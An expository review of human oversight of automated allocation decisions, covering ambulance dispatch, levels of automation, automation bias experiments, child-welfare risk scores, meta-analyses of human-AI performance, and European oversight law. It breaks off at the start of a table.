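# Human oversight of automated allocation decisions: how operators perform and what this implies for AI decision aids

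## What semi-automated allocation is and what its operators do

An allocation system is a computer system that assigns scarce resources to competing demands, or recommends how to assign them. The resource might be an ambulance, a factory machine, an aircraft or warehouse stock. In a semi-automated system, a person called the operator can accept, change or add to the computer's decisions.

Ambulance dispatch is an example of semi-automated allocation. Suppose one ambulance becomes free while two patients are waiting, neither of whom seems to be in immediate danger to the nurses who took the calls. The dispatcher selects both patients on the screen, and the computer calculates a risk score for each from the record of the call. It marks the patient with the higher score, in red when the model's confidence is high and in orange otherwise. The dispatcher confers with the nurses, then either follows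 this recommendation or overrides it by sending the ambulance to the other patient. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement at two Swedish centres, where the mark raised the share of cases in which the first ambulance went to the sicker patient from 62.5% to 68.3%.

Operators can have good reason to depart from the system's ranking. Before consulting the computer, the Swedish dispatchers set aside any pair of patients whose priority depended on something other than illness, such as when one was outdoors and at risk of hypothermia or already had healthcare staff with them. Hill, Lederman and colleagues (2026), in *Stewarding scarce response capacity*, interviewed 13 Swedish dispatchers, who also worried about calls that had not come in yet. They described letting less urgent patients wait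 past the target time to avoid sending away an area's last ambulance. They also weighed sending a distant vehicle now against waiting for a nearer one that would soon be free. The risk score includes none of this, because it only ranks patients by how ill they are likely to be. Relevant information that the operator knows and the system does not use is called private information, and it is much of the reason for having an operator at all.

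### The main arrangements

The same dispatcher could work under several arrangements. In a manual decision, the computer shows the queue and the dispatcher chooses a patient. With a recommendation, the computer proposes a patient but does not send the ambulance until the dispatcher acts. Both arrangements have a human in the loop in the strict sense that no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it.

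If the default is reversed, the computer assigns the ambulance and the vehicle leaves unless the dispatcher objects. The dispatcher can still override the computer, but has limited time to do so. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe both arrangements in the Patriot air-defence missile. In its semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each launch, which engineers call management by consent. In its automatic mode, management by exception, the operator has about 15 seconds to veto the computer's choice. Crews typically left the system in automatic mode, and in 2003 Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. Cummings and her co-authors judged that 15 seconds was not enough to sort out false radar targets and establish whether an aircraft was friendly. How much control an override gives an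 operator therefore depends on how long they have and what they can find out in that time.

Screening, also called deferral, divides the work by case. The computer dispatches by itself when two patients' scores are far apart, and passes close calls to the dispatcher. Under supervisory control, the dispatcher does not decide individual cases while things run normally. The computer works through the queue while the dispatcher watches the map, occasionally adjusts the instructions, and steps in when something looks wrong. Cummings and colleagues define supervisory control as a person intermittently giving commands to, and receiving feedback from, a computer that is connected to the process itself. In full automation, nobody steps in and the computer's choice is final.

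### From Fitts's list to levels of automation

Engineers and psychologists were debating how to divide work between people and machines well before computers could rank patients. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a research plan for American air traffic control, listed what each did better. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, seeing patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long-term memory, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and forcefully, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once.

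Taken literally, the Fitts list means automating whatever the machine does better and leaving the rest to the operator. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, survey decades of complaints that this approach is static and overlooks what a person and a machine can do jointly. They still defend the list as a rough approximation that captures the main reason people automate tasks.

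The 1951 group was more cautious than its list suggests. It warned that nobody could foresee what machines might one day do, and it would surely have classed ranking patients, which risk scores now do, as a matter of judgement. Two of its other remarks hold up better today than the list does. The first was that, other things being equal, the best-informed person should make the decision, so the pilot should decide about icing and fuel and the ground controller about traffic across a wide area. The second was that people are poor monitors. Fitts and colleagues called watching an automatic system "one of the worst kinds of work situations" for anyone who had to stay alert, and proposed that machines should monitor people instead.

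Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) gives the scale in its later, standard wording. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a complete set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it allows the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before acting. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first, then informs the person always at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if its program provides for it at level 9. At level 10 it acts with no human involvement.

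The Swedish mark is at level 4 and the Patriot's automatic mode is at level 6. Screening has no single level because the computer acts alone on clear cases and passes close ones to the operator. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that he and Verplank had wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and had never intended the levels as design guidance. Cummings reports that engineers still found the levels useful because they gave them a language for arguing about competing designs.

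A single number for the level of automation doesn't show which functions are automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides automation into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and gives each its own level. Under this scheme, the Swedish software does most of the analysis and only advises on the decision. A nurse gathers the information by telephone, and a dispatcher sends the vehicle.

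### Four numbers for judging an arrangement

Levels of automation describe which tasks the operator does and which the machine does. Evaluating an arrangement requires four measures of accuracy: the operator's alone, the machine's alone, that of the two together, and the best the two could achieve together.

In an invented example, a dispatcher has to choose between two patients in each of 100 pairs, and the ambulance crews later establish which patient needed the vehicle more. Working alone, the dispatcher picks the right patient in 70 pairs and the computer in 80. Both are right in 60 pairs, only the computer is right in 20, only the dispatcher is right in 10, and neither is right in 10.

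The pair could get at most 90 cases right, which is the 60 that both get right plus the 30 that only one gets right, provided that the right answer always prevails. This maximum depends on how their errors overlap, so it can't be calculated from the two accuracies alone. If the dispatcher had still been right 70 times, but only in cases where the computer was right too, the maximum would have been 80, and choosing carefully between the two answers could not have improved on the computer. Choosing between answers also can't correct the 10 cases that both get wrong, and because the two agree, nothing on the screen prompts a second look. Calling a patient back might correct a few of these cases.

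What the pair actually achieves turns on the 30 disagreements. Say the dispatcher gives way to the computer in 12 of the 20 cases where it is right, and in 6 of the 10 where it is wrong. The total is 60 + 12 + 4, or 76. The eight good recommendations that the dispatcher turned down are under-reliance, rejecting the system when it is right. The six bad ones that the dispatcher accepted are over-reliance, following the system when it is wrong. (Strictly, the dispatcher also follows a wrong recommendation in the 10 cases where both err, but would have made those mistakes without the computer.)

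The dispatcher and computer together score 76, which is better than the dispatcher alone (70) but worse than the computer alone (80). The system therefore falls short of complementarity, where person and machine together do better than either alone. An evaluator who compared the system only with the dispatcher would call it a success, but one who also saw the computer's score might wonder what the dispatcher was adding.

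Many evaluations also report compliance, the share of cases in which the operator's decision matches the recommendation. Compliance is easy to measure because it doesn't require knowing which decisions were right, but for the same reason it cannot measure the quality of decisions. The dispatcher in the example complied in 88 of 100 cases. In 70 of these, the dispatcher's initial choice already matched the recommendation, and in the other 18 the dispatcher switched to it. The table below keeps the same 100 cases and changes only which recommendations the dispatcher follows.

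| How the dispatcher handles disagreements | Follows the computer when it is right (of 20) | Follows the computer when it is wrong (of 10) | Compliance | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never gives way | 0 | 0 | 70% | 70 |
| Gives way with middling judgement | 12 | 6 | 88% | 76 |
| Gives way with good judgement | 18 | 0 | 88% | 88 |
| Gives way with bad judgement | 8 | 10 | 88% | 68 |
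| Always gives way | 20 | 10 | 100% | 80 |
| Gives way only when the computer is right | 20 | 0 | 90% | 90 |

Three dispatchers who comply with the computer equally often make 68, 76 and 88 right decisions, and the one who makes 68 would have done better without it. Raising compliance does not solve the problem. A dispatcher who always complies makes the same 80 right decisions as the computer, while the one who achieves the best possible result complies 90% of the time.

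In experiments, people working with a machine sometimes do worse than the machine alone and sometimes better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe a study that used the same experimental design for several tasks. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%, which is an example of complementarity. They suspect that people who are better than the machine at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

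The hotel reviews are closer to the average result. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found that people working with AI beat people alone by 0.64 on a standardised scale (roughly, standard deviations), but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. They call the gain over people alone augmentation, and they use synergy for what is here called complementarity. In more than 95% of the systems they examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the findings apply to recommendations and are of little use for judging screening or supervisory control. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) objects that experiments of this kind give people little chance to learn how to work with the AI, so the findings may also understate what practised operators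 can do.

There are broadly three views of what operators should do. The first is that they should make the final decision. The second is that law and practice are based on expectations that operators fall far short of, and should rely on them far less. The third is that people should decide only the cases where their judgement adds most, and the machine should decide the rest. The disagreement is partly about values, but much of it is factual and depends on four questions. Do operators have private information, and do they use it well? How much of their ability to tell good recommendations from bad do they keep under a heavy workload, when decisions arrive faster than anyone can think them through? Does proficiency, the skill that comes with training and experience, make operators better at choosing when to override the machine, or only more willing to? Does the machine's uncertainty match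 its actual errors closely enough for operators to act on it, and do they act on it?

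## The case for giving the operator the last word

The first argument for letting operators decide last is that an automated allocation system considers only the facts its designers chose in advance. Anything they didn't think of, couldn't measure or considered unimportant has no effect on its decisions, even when it matters a great deal. Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, calls automated schedulers "brittle" for this reason.

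Designers can add a missing fact once they know about it, but they cannot anticipate every omission. On this view, the remedy is a person who is present when an unusual case arises and has the power to override the computer. The Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) gives everyday examples in a consultation paper, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). A fraud detector flags an enormous sum that a clerk can see results from a misplaced comma. Another program draws the wrong conclusion from an address field left empty because the person's address is secret for their protection. A third marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late on the day of a dentist's appointment.

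People who know what information a system lacks can still struggle to supply it. Powell and colleagues hoped to compare a new truck-routing system with the dispatchers who already did the job, but the dispatchers didn't seem to enter everything they knew into the system. The team concluded in 2002 that the information was too intricate to enter effectively.

The case for human oversight doesn't depend on people being good at calculation. Fulop (1992), in *A Comparison of Alphanumeric, Direct Manipulation Graphic, and Equivalent Interface Design*, cites a 1964 study of a shoebox factory where there were about 4 × 10¹⁵ ways to schedule 20 orders, far too many for anyone to compare. She argues for keeping a human scheduler because programmed rules suit well-defined, recurring problems, while people can handle ambiguous problems and sudden changes of plan. Such changes were common because advanced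 manufacturing systems could be down as much as 60% of the time, and somebody had to reroute the jobs.

Azani, Tan and colleagues (2025) make much the same case about today's production-planning software in *Marrying math and mind*. When a supplier fails to deliver, the software may not have that information in time, whereas a planner can adapt and negotiate with the outside world. But little research in this field supports the claim. Their search found 59,404 publications on production planning, and they ended up with 24 on how people and planning systems work together.

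The incompleteness argument shows that some overrides will improve decisions, but not that overrides help on balance. An operator who corrects 10 omissions and wrongly overrules the computer in 15 other cases has made things worse. Operators can also correct some omissions without overriding the computer. An operator who knows that a machine has broken down could enter that information and let the computer work out a new schedule, although the experience with the truck dispatchers suggests that this has limits. Defenders of giving operators the last word therefore need evidence that operators use it well.

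### People against dispatching rules

Some of the oldest evidence comes from laboratory experiments on scheduling. Typically, a volunteer sees a set of jobs and machines on a screen and decides which machine should do each job, and when. The researchers score the schedule, for instance by how late the most overdue job is or how often the machines are busy. They then compare that score with the score of a dispatching rule, a fixed instruction such as "do the shortest job first".

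Nakamura and Salvendy ran an experiment of this kind in 1988. Their computer displayed the state of the schedule as text, and they recorded how participants explained their choices. Like other researchers, they found that people did much better on average than fixed rules when the problem was complex or kept changing. Fulop counts their experiment among the evidence that people and machines schedule better together than either does alone, because people make the system more flexible. However, some schedulers in these experiments did worse than the rules, and researchers found it hard to explain why people's methods and results differed so much.

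Sanderson reviewed 25 years of research on human scheduling in 1989. She suggested that scheduling might need its own research field because it consists of separate choices, while specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) had mostly studied continuous control. The experiments had mostly tested whether people or rules did better, so they explained little about how people schedule. Crawford and colleagues complained in 1999 that laboratory tasks also lacked the uncertainty of a real factory, where interruptions, motivation and relations with colleagues may matter more than the number of machines.

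Two further problems limit what defenders can conclude from these results. First, dispatching rules are a weak benchmark, because a rule like "shortest job first" uses one feature of each job and never plans ahead. Beating one is little evidence of how a person would fare against a modern optimiser. Second, the volunteers had little or no private information, since everything that mattered was on the screen. Any who beat the rules did so by looking ahead or balancing several goals, and a better program could do both. The experiments therefore support the defenders' conclusion but don't test their main argument for it, which is that operators know things the program doesn't.

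In Baek (1999), participants scheduled jobs on a computerised Gantt chart, which shows each job as a bar along a timeline. With all the jobs known from the start, the participants beat commonly used dispatching rules when there were several objectives to satisfy. In another experiment, some participants began with a computer-generated schedule, while others made their own first. On complex problems, people did significantly better when they started from their own schedule. Baek's explanation is that help from a computer is less useful when it doesn't fit the way people solve the problem.

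If this holds more widely, an operator who only corrects the computer's proposal may contribute less than one who forms a view first. But Liu, Fuld and colleagues found in 1993 that people checking schedules they had made themselves were slow to notice that the schedules could be better, and reluctant to say so.

### Child-welfare workers and the wrong risk scores

For years, the best-known field evidence for this view came from an accident involving the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The hotline's workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate, and it can't investigate them all. In August 2016 the county began giving them a computer-generated risk score from 1 to 20, which used hundreds of items in public records to predict, among other things, whether a child would end up in care. If the predicted risk of care was high enough,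 the screen marked the case for mandatory investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to turn it down.

The county later discovered that a fault had been feeding the model some wrong values, often zeros instead of the recorded values. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were badly off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with workers' decisions on 11,802 reports where the law left workers a choice.

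The workers took the tool into account. Among cases that deserved the mandatory mark, the share they sent for investigation rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards. But they also seemed to notice many of its mistakes. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of the cases whose true score was higher for investigation, against about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group, compared with 15% of the rest, which suggests the workers had been right to worry.

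Workers were less good at catching overestimates than underestimates. They overrode the mandatory mark more often when it was wrong (43% of the time, compared with 34% overall), but most of the false alarms still led to an investigation. Below the highest scores, there was little sign that workers could spot an overestimate at all.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could hear the caller's account and look up the correct records themselves, and had time to do so. These workers had also learned to make the decision before the score was introduced. Because the study is retrospective, it can't separate these influences. It is good evidence that operators can protect people against a malfunction that nobody foresaw. It is less informative about the omissions central to the incompleteness argument, because much of the information the faulty scores got wrong was recorded correctly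 in the county's own database.

Later work on the same county found that human discretion also reduced racial disparities. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) estimated that relying on the tool alone would have meant investigating 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. In their original analysis, the tool alone had been 4.5 points more accurate than workers using it. After the county sent corrected data, the tool alone was two points less accurate, and they concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate.

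Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, describe a later randomised trial of a similar tool, covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which families to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could see a risk score, which they were free to ignore. Over the following months, children in those households had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries than children in the other households. A broader index of harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

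The way the teams achieved this supports the case for human judgement. They carried out no more investigations than before and didn't shift them towards children with high scores. They seem instead to have become better at choosing among children on other grounds. The score reflected a family's past dealings with the authorities but not the new allegation, because the call notes never reached the servers that calculated it. A child with no history could therefore have a low score and still be the subject of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law required the county to investigate. Notes from the meetings suggest that seeing the score led teams to talk more about who had custody of the children and what had recently changed at home.

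The trial compared teams with a score to teams without one, so it doesn't directly show that the teams should have had the last word. State law didn't allow the computer alone to decide for any group of families, so Grimon and Mills estimated how such a group would have fared. They assumed, in the computer's favour, that no child would have been worse off if the computer had cancelled an investigation that the workers wanted. Even so, workers with the score did slightly better than the computer alone, though the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Because the assumption favoured the computer, this result supports keeping the workers in the decision. It is weaker support for keeping them there permanently, because the score was known to leave out the allegation, and a system with access to the call notes could take it into account.

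Evidence from other professions also supports giving the operator the last word, with similar reservations. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a randomised trial of student advising at Georgia State University, which estimated that about two-thirds of advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context that the algorithm lacked. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, perhaps because they were better at picking out what mattered in the additional information they had. Because the sample was small and only some judges did better, the study hardly supports giving every judge the last word on grounds of accuracy.

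### Responsibility and the right to be heard

Many defenders of human oversight would want a person to decide even if the computer were just as accurate. When a decision does serious harm, somebody should have to explain and answer for it, and a computer can't take the blame. The person affected should also be able to put their case to someone who could be persuaded. The AP gives the example of a civil servant who used to assess a family's finances by talking to them at home. If an online form replaces the visit, the family can only report what the form asks about. The AP regards human judgement as a way to protect people's dignity, though it admits that human judgement is hard to define and that people have prejudices of their own.

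Accountability may also make operators more careful. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which it reduced automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. But the effect depends on what operators are held accountable for. If an organisation punishes a mistaken override more harshly than following a mistaken recommendation, the operator's safest course is to agree with the computer.

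European law already contains a version of this moral case. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

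The European data protection authorities' guidelines require human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", so that organisations can't get round Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on everything. According to the AP, reviewers should be able to judge whether facts outside the algorithm's data are relevant. If they aren't free to do so, the decision may still count as solely automated. The incompleteness argument is therefore part of a legal test for decisions about people, but not for decisions such as which machine gets the next job.

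Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes setting priorities for the dispatch of emergency services, so the Act covers software like the Swedish ambulance tool. However, Article 14 requires less than many defenders of the last word want. It generally doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so a dispatcher who monitors an automatic system might satisfy it, provided they can intervene in practice.

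These duties do not apply yet either. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amendment had postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### Authority, time and competence

One objection is that a right to override may exist in law but not in practice. Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who studies how governments use algorithms, has made this criticism of oversight laws in general. The AP itself quotes research on content moderators at a large social network, who had a few seconds to judge each post that an algorithm had flagged. They were poorly paid and typically had no legal or technical qualifications. The researcher doubted that they were really making decisions, and suspected that the company employed them partly to give an impression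 of human control.

Defenders can accept all this and reply that the company never really gave its moderators the last word. Besides formal authority to change a decision, operators need enough time to consider it and the competence to judge it. In one of the AP's examples, a manager receives an alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person, but nobody has explained how to correct the system. In Allegheny County, by contrast, workers had to ask a supervisor before rejecting a mandatory investigation, and they still rejected about a third.

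The AP sets no minimum time for a review, because a reasonable amount depends on the decision, but it warns against daily targets. The Colorado trial gives some idea of how much time can be adequate. The Patriot crews had 15 seconds, while about a quarter of the Colorado teams' discussions lasted 15 minutes or more, and the reduction in harm was concentrated in those longer discussions. These were also harder cases, so the extra time may not have been what helped.

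This reply can't be tested if every failure of oversight is taken as proof that the operator lacked authority, time or competence. Its defenders have to say beforehand how much of each is enough, and then check whether operators who have that much catch the computer's mistakes. The AP suggests a test that would help, in which reviewers make some decisions before they see the algorithm's output and the organisation compares the two. Baek's result suggests that working in this order might also improve the decisions.

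Competence may be the hardest of the three to maintain. The AP asks whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm. The Allegheny workers could, because they had done so for years, but De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether workers who joined after the tool arrived would be as good at noticing its errors. Operators could keep this skill by deciding some cases without a recommendation, as the AP proposes, but an organisation that bought the software to save time has little incentive to arrange this.

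## The case against relying on human override

Critics of human override agree that operators often lack authority, time or competence, but doubt that supplying all three would be enough. They argue that people are badly suited to checking a machine that usually does the job better than they do, so a right to override often makes decisions less accurate while reassuring everyone else that somebody is catching the errors.

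### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983) made the classic version of this argument in *Ironies of Automation*, drawing on industrial process plants and aircraft cockpits. In her account, designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much of the job as they can. Operators are left with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which tend to be rare and difficult.

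Automation also removes the practice that people need for these hard cases. Skilled operators can correct a process with a few smooth actions because they do it often. Once the computer takes over, that skill fades, along with the knowledge of how the plant behaves that they gained by acting and seeing what happened. Yet operators have to step in when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the plants of the time depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

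Between emergencies, the operator has to watch a machine that seldom fails. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

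Even an alert and practised operator faces what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The computer decides faster than the operator and takes more factors into account, so the operator can't check its working in time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is hard to see why the operator should overrule it.

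Not all of this carries over to allocation. A dispatcher who receives a recommendation for each ambulance still gets practice and has plenty to do, so the half-hour limit matters mostly under supervisory control. The "impossible task" argument applies more widely, but it doesn't account for private information. A dispatcher who knows that a patient is lying outdoors can tell that the computer has missed something without redoing its calculation. Bainbridge also didn't want to remove operators. She recommended regular hands-on practice or simulator training, and thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training because their operators rarely have to step in.

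### Automation bias in the laboratory

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment on 80 students that became a standard reference on automation bias. The students made eight simulated flights, tracking a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Over the eight flights, they had to press a button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned them the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and map were always right. The aid missed six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

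On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six false instructions (65%), and almost a quarter of them followed all six. They guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, below its true rate of 94%, so they didn't follow the false instructions out of great faith in it.

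The aid still improved the students' overall score, from 83.7 correct responses to 88.7, so the experiment isn't evidence against using such aids. It counts more against relying on human override, because a machine that carried out all of the aid's instructions would have scored 88. The students also had instruments they knew were never wrong, yet they scored less than one point higher than that machine would have.

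Pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit computer gave a false warning of an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, although they later said in a questionnaire that the computer's message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

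More accurate AI could make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

It is harder to identify automation bias outside the laboratory. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, staff using RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions are correct. These figures suggest rubber-stamping but don't prove it, because agreeing with RisCanvi will usually be right if it correctly rates most prisoners as low-risk.

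### When people do intervene

Automation bias makes people override too little, but they can also override in the wrong places. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland to predict American high-school students' percentile ranks in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family socio-economic status. They chose to receive recommendations from either a statistical model or another person, knowing that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The two recommendations for each student were almost identical. In one condition, 108 participants had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the 184 in the other condition could adjust it freely.

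People chose the model 66% of the time when they couldn't adjust its recommendation, and being able to adjust it raised this by 7 percentage points. It also made people more confident in their answers but slightly less accurate, with the average error rising from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. An organisation might accept a loss this small if letting staff adjust the recommendations persuaded them to use a good model.

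Participants adjusted 60% of the least accurate quarter of recommendations, compared with 64% of the rest. Their adjustments to the least accurate quarter were also smaller, averaging 9.6 percentiles against 11.3 for the rest. Sele and Chugunova concluded that people had failed to act as an "emergency brake".

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a much larger experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. For each of 12 pairs of applicants, participants chose which one to hire or lend to, and they earned more if that applicant did well. Some decided alone. Others saw grades from a "generic" AI, which strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans, or from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants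 which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Those deciding alone favoured women, those using the fair AI showed no such preference, and those using the discriminatory AI discriminated against women. Participants also overrode the fair AI in favour of the kinds of applicant they had said they preferred, and their preferences affected their choices as much with an AI as without one. The fair AI did not reduce discrimination by nationality.

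Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, because participants followed the advice so little. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants picked the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either AI, so those who followed the discriminatory one had a financial reason to, and the experiment can't show what they would have done if only fairness had been at stake. In interviews, though, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so the incentive may have been realistic.

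### What the pooled experiments show

The critics' broadest evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 on the standardised scale. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. This is a problem for defenders of override, because organisations often buy a machine because it is better at the task. The average loss was 0.27 in tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, as allocation usually does. Tasks that involved creating something showed an average gain of 0.19, though this could have been due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

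*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect in either direction, which gave some reason to hope that the problem was fading. Newer evidence is less encouraging. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse experiments on generative AI, which the earlier analysis had mostly not covered. Across 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination fell 0.35 short of the better of the person or the AI alone.

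The uncertainty ranges for the old and new losses overlap, so this doesn't show that the problem is getting worse. But the two analyses have almost no studies in common, so the original result is unlikely to have been a quirk of older AI systems. Some caution is needed because the authors checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although the analysis can't establish that dividing the work was the cause.

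Practice might also help people perform better with AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants typically had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never learned which of their answers were right. Only 10 papers included conditions that gave participants this feedback. In those conditions, the human and AI together scored 0.12 above the better of the two alone, compared with 0.17 below in the other conditions, though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

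The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its answers, with 0.30 ahead with feedback and 0.31 behind without it. None of the studies varied feedback at random, so another difference between them may explain the contrast. Feedback is also hard to get in many real jobs, which is why Sele and Chugunova left it out of their experiment. A child-welfare worker who turns down a report may never find out whether that was a mistake.

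### Green's case against oversight policies

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents and found that they rarely cite evidence that people can oversee algorithms. He cites American judges who often override recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raises detention rates, and who often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London believed a live facial-recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they actually were. Green acknowledges that the Allegheny child-welfare workers caught many errors, but thinks most of the evidence suggests that people oversee algorithms poorly.

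Green also argues that oversight policies make bad algorithms easier to adopt. He says officials who doubt an algorithm's accuracy, or think it leaves out something essential, should fix it or stop using it. The promise that a person can override the algorithm lets them avoid doing either. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided that they kept their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score meant to improve sentencing has to change some sentences, and is pointless if it can't.

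Oversight can also shift blame onto the operator. When Detroit police arrested a man because of a mistaken facial-recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the way officers had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the police leadership and the companies bore more of the responsibility because they had chosen to put such a system into use.

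He proposes institutional oversight instead. A government agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that any human oversight it relied on would work. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the algorithm, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve new surveillance technology. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be banned. For other uses, a trustworthy algorithm could decide largely or entirely alone when a decision needs little discretion. People would decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In the cases in between, people would decide without the algorithm unless rigorous research showed that it helped.

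Requiring approval in advance would probably have stopped a system like Detroit's, but it has drawbacks. Both meta-analyses found that people with AI usually do better than people alone, so withholding algorithms until they have been shown to work would mean some worse decisions in the meantime. Advance approval also can't catch faults that appear later. In Allegheny County, workers protected families from scores that the county didn't yet know were wrong. Green also wants agencies to keep monitoring their systems, but that may not help until somebody notices the fault.

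### Twelve assumptions about oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published similar criticisms in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* in September 2025. The paper lists twelve mistaken assumptions, with an example for each. Two are about the technology, seven about how people and machines interact, and three about how people behave.

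| Mistaken assumption | Example given by the EDPS |
|---|---|
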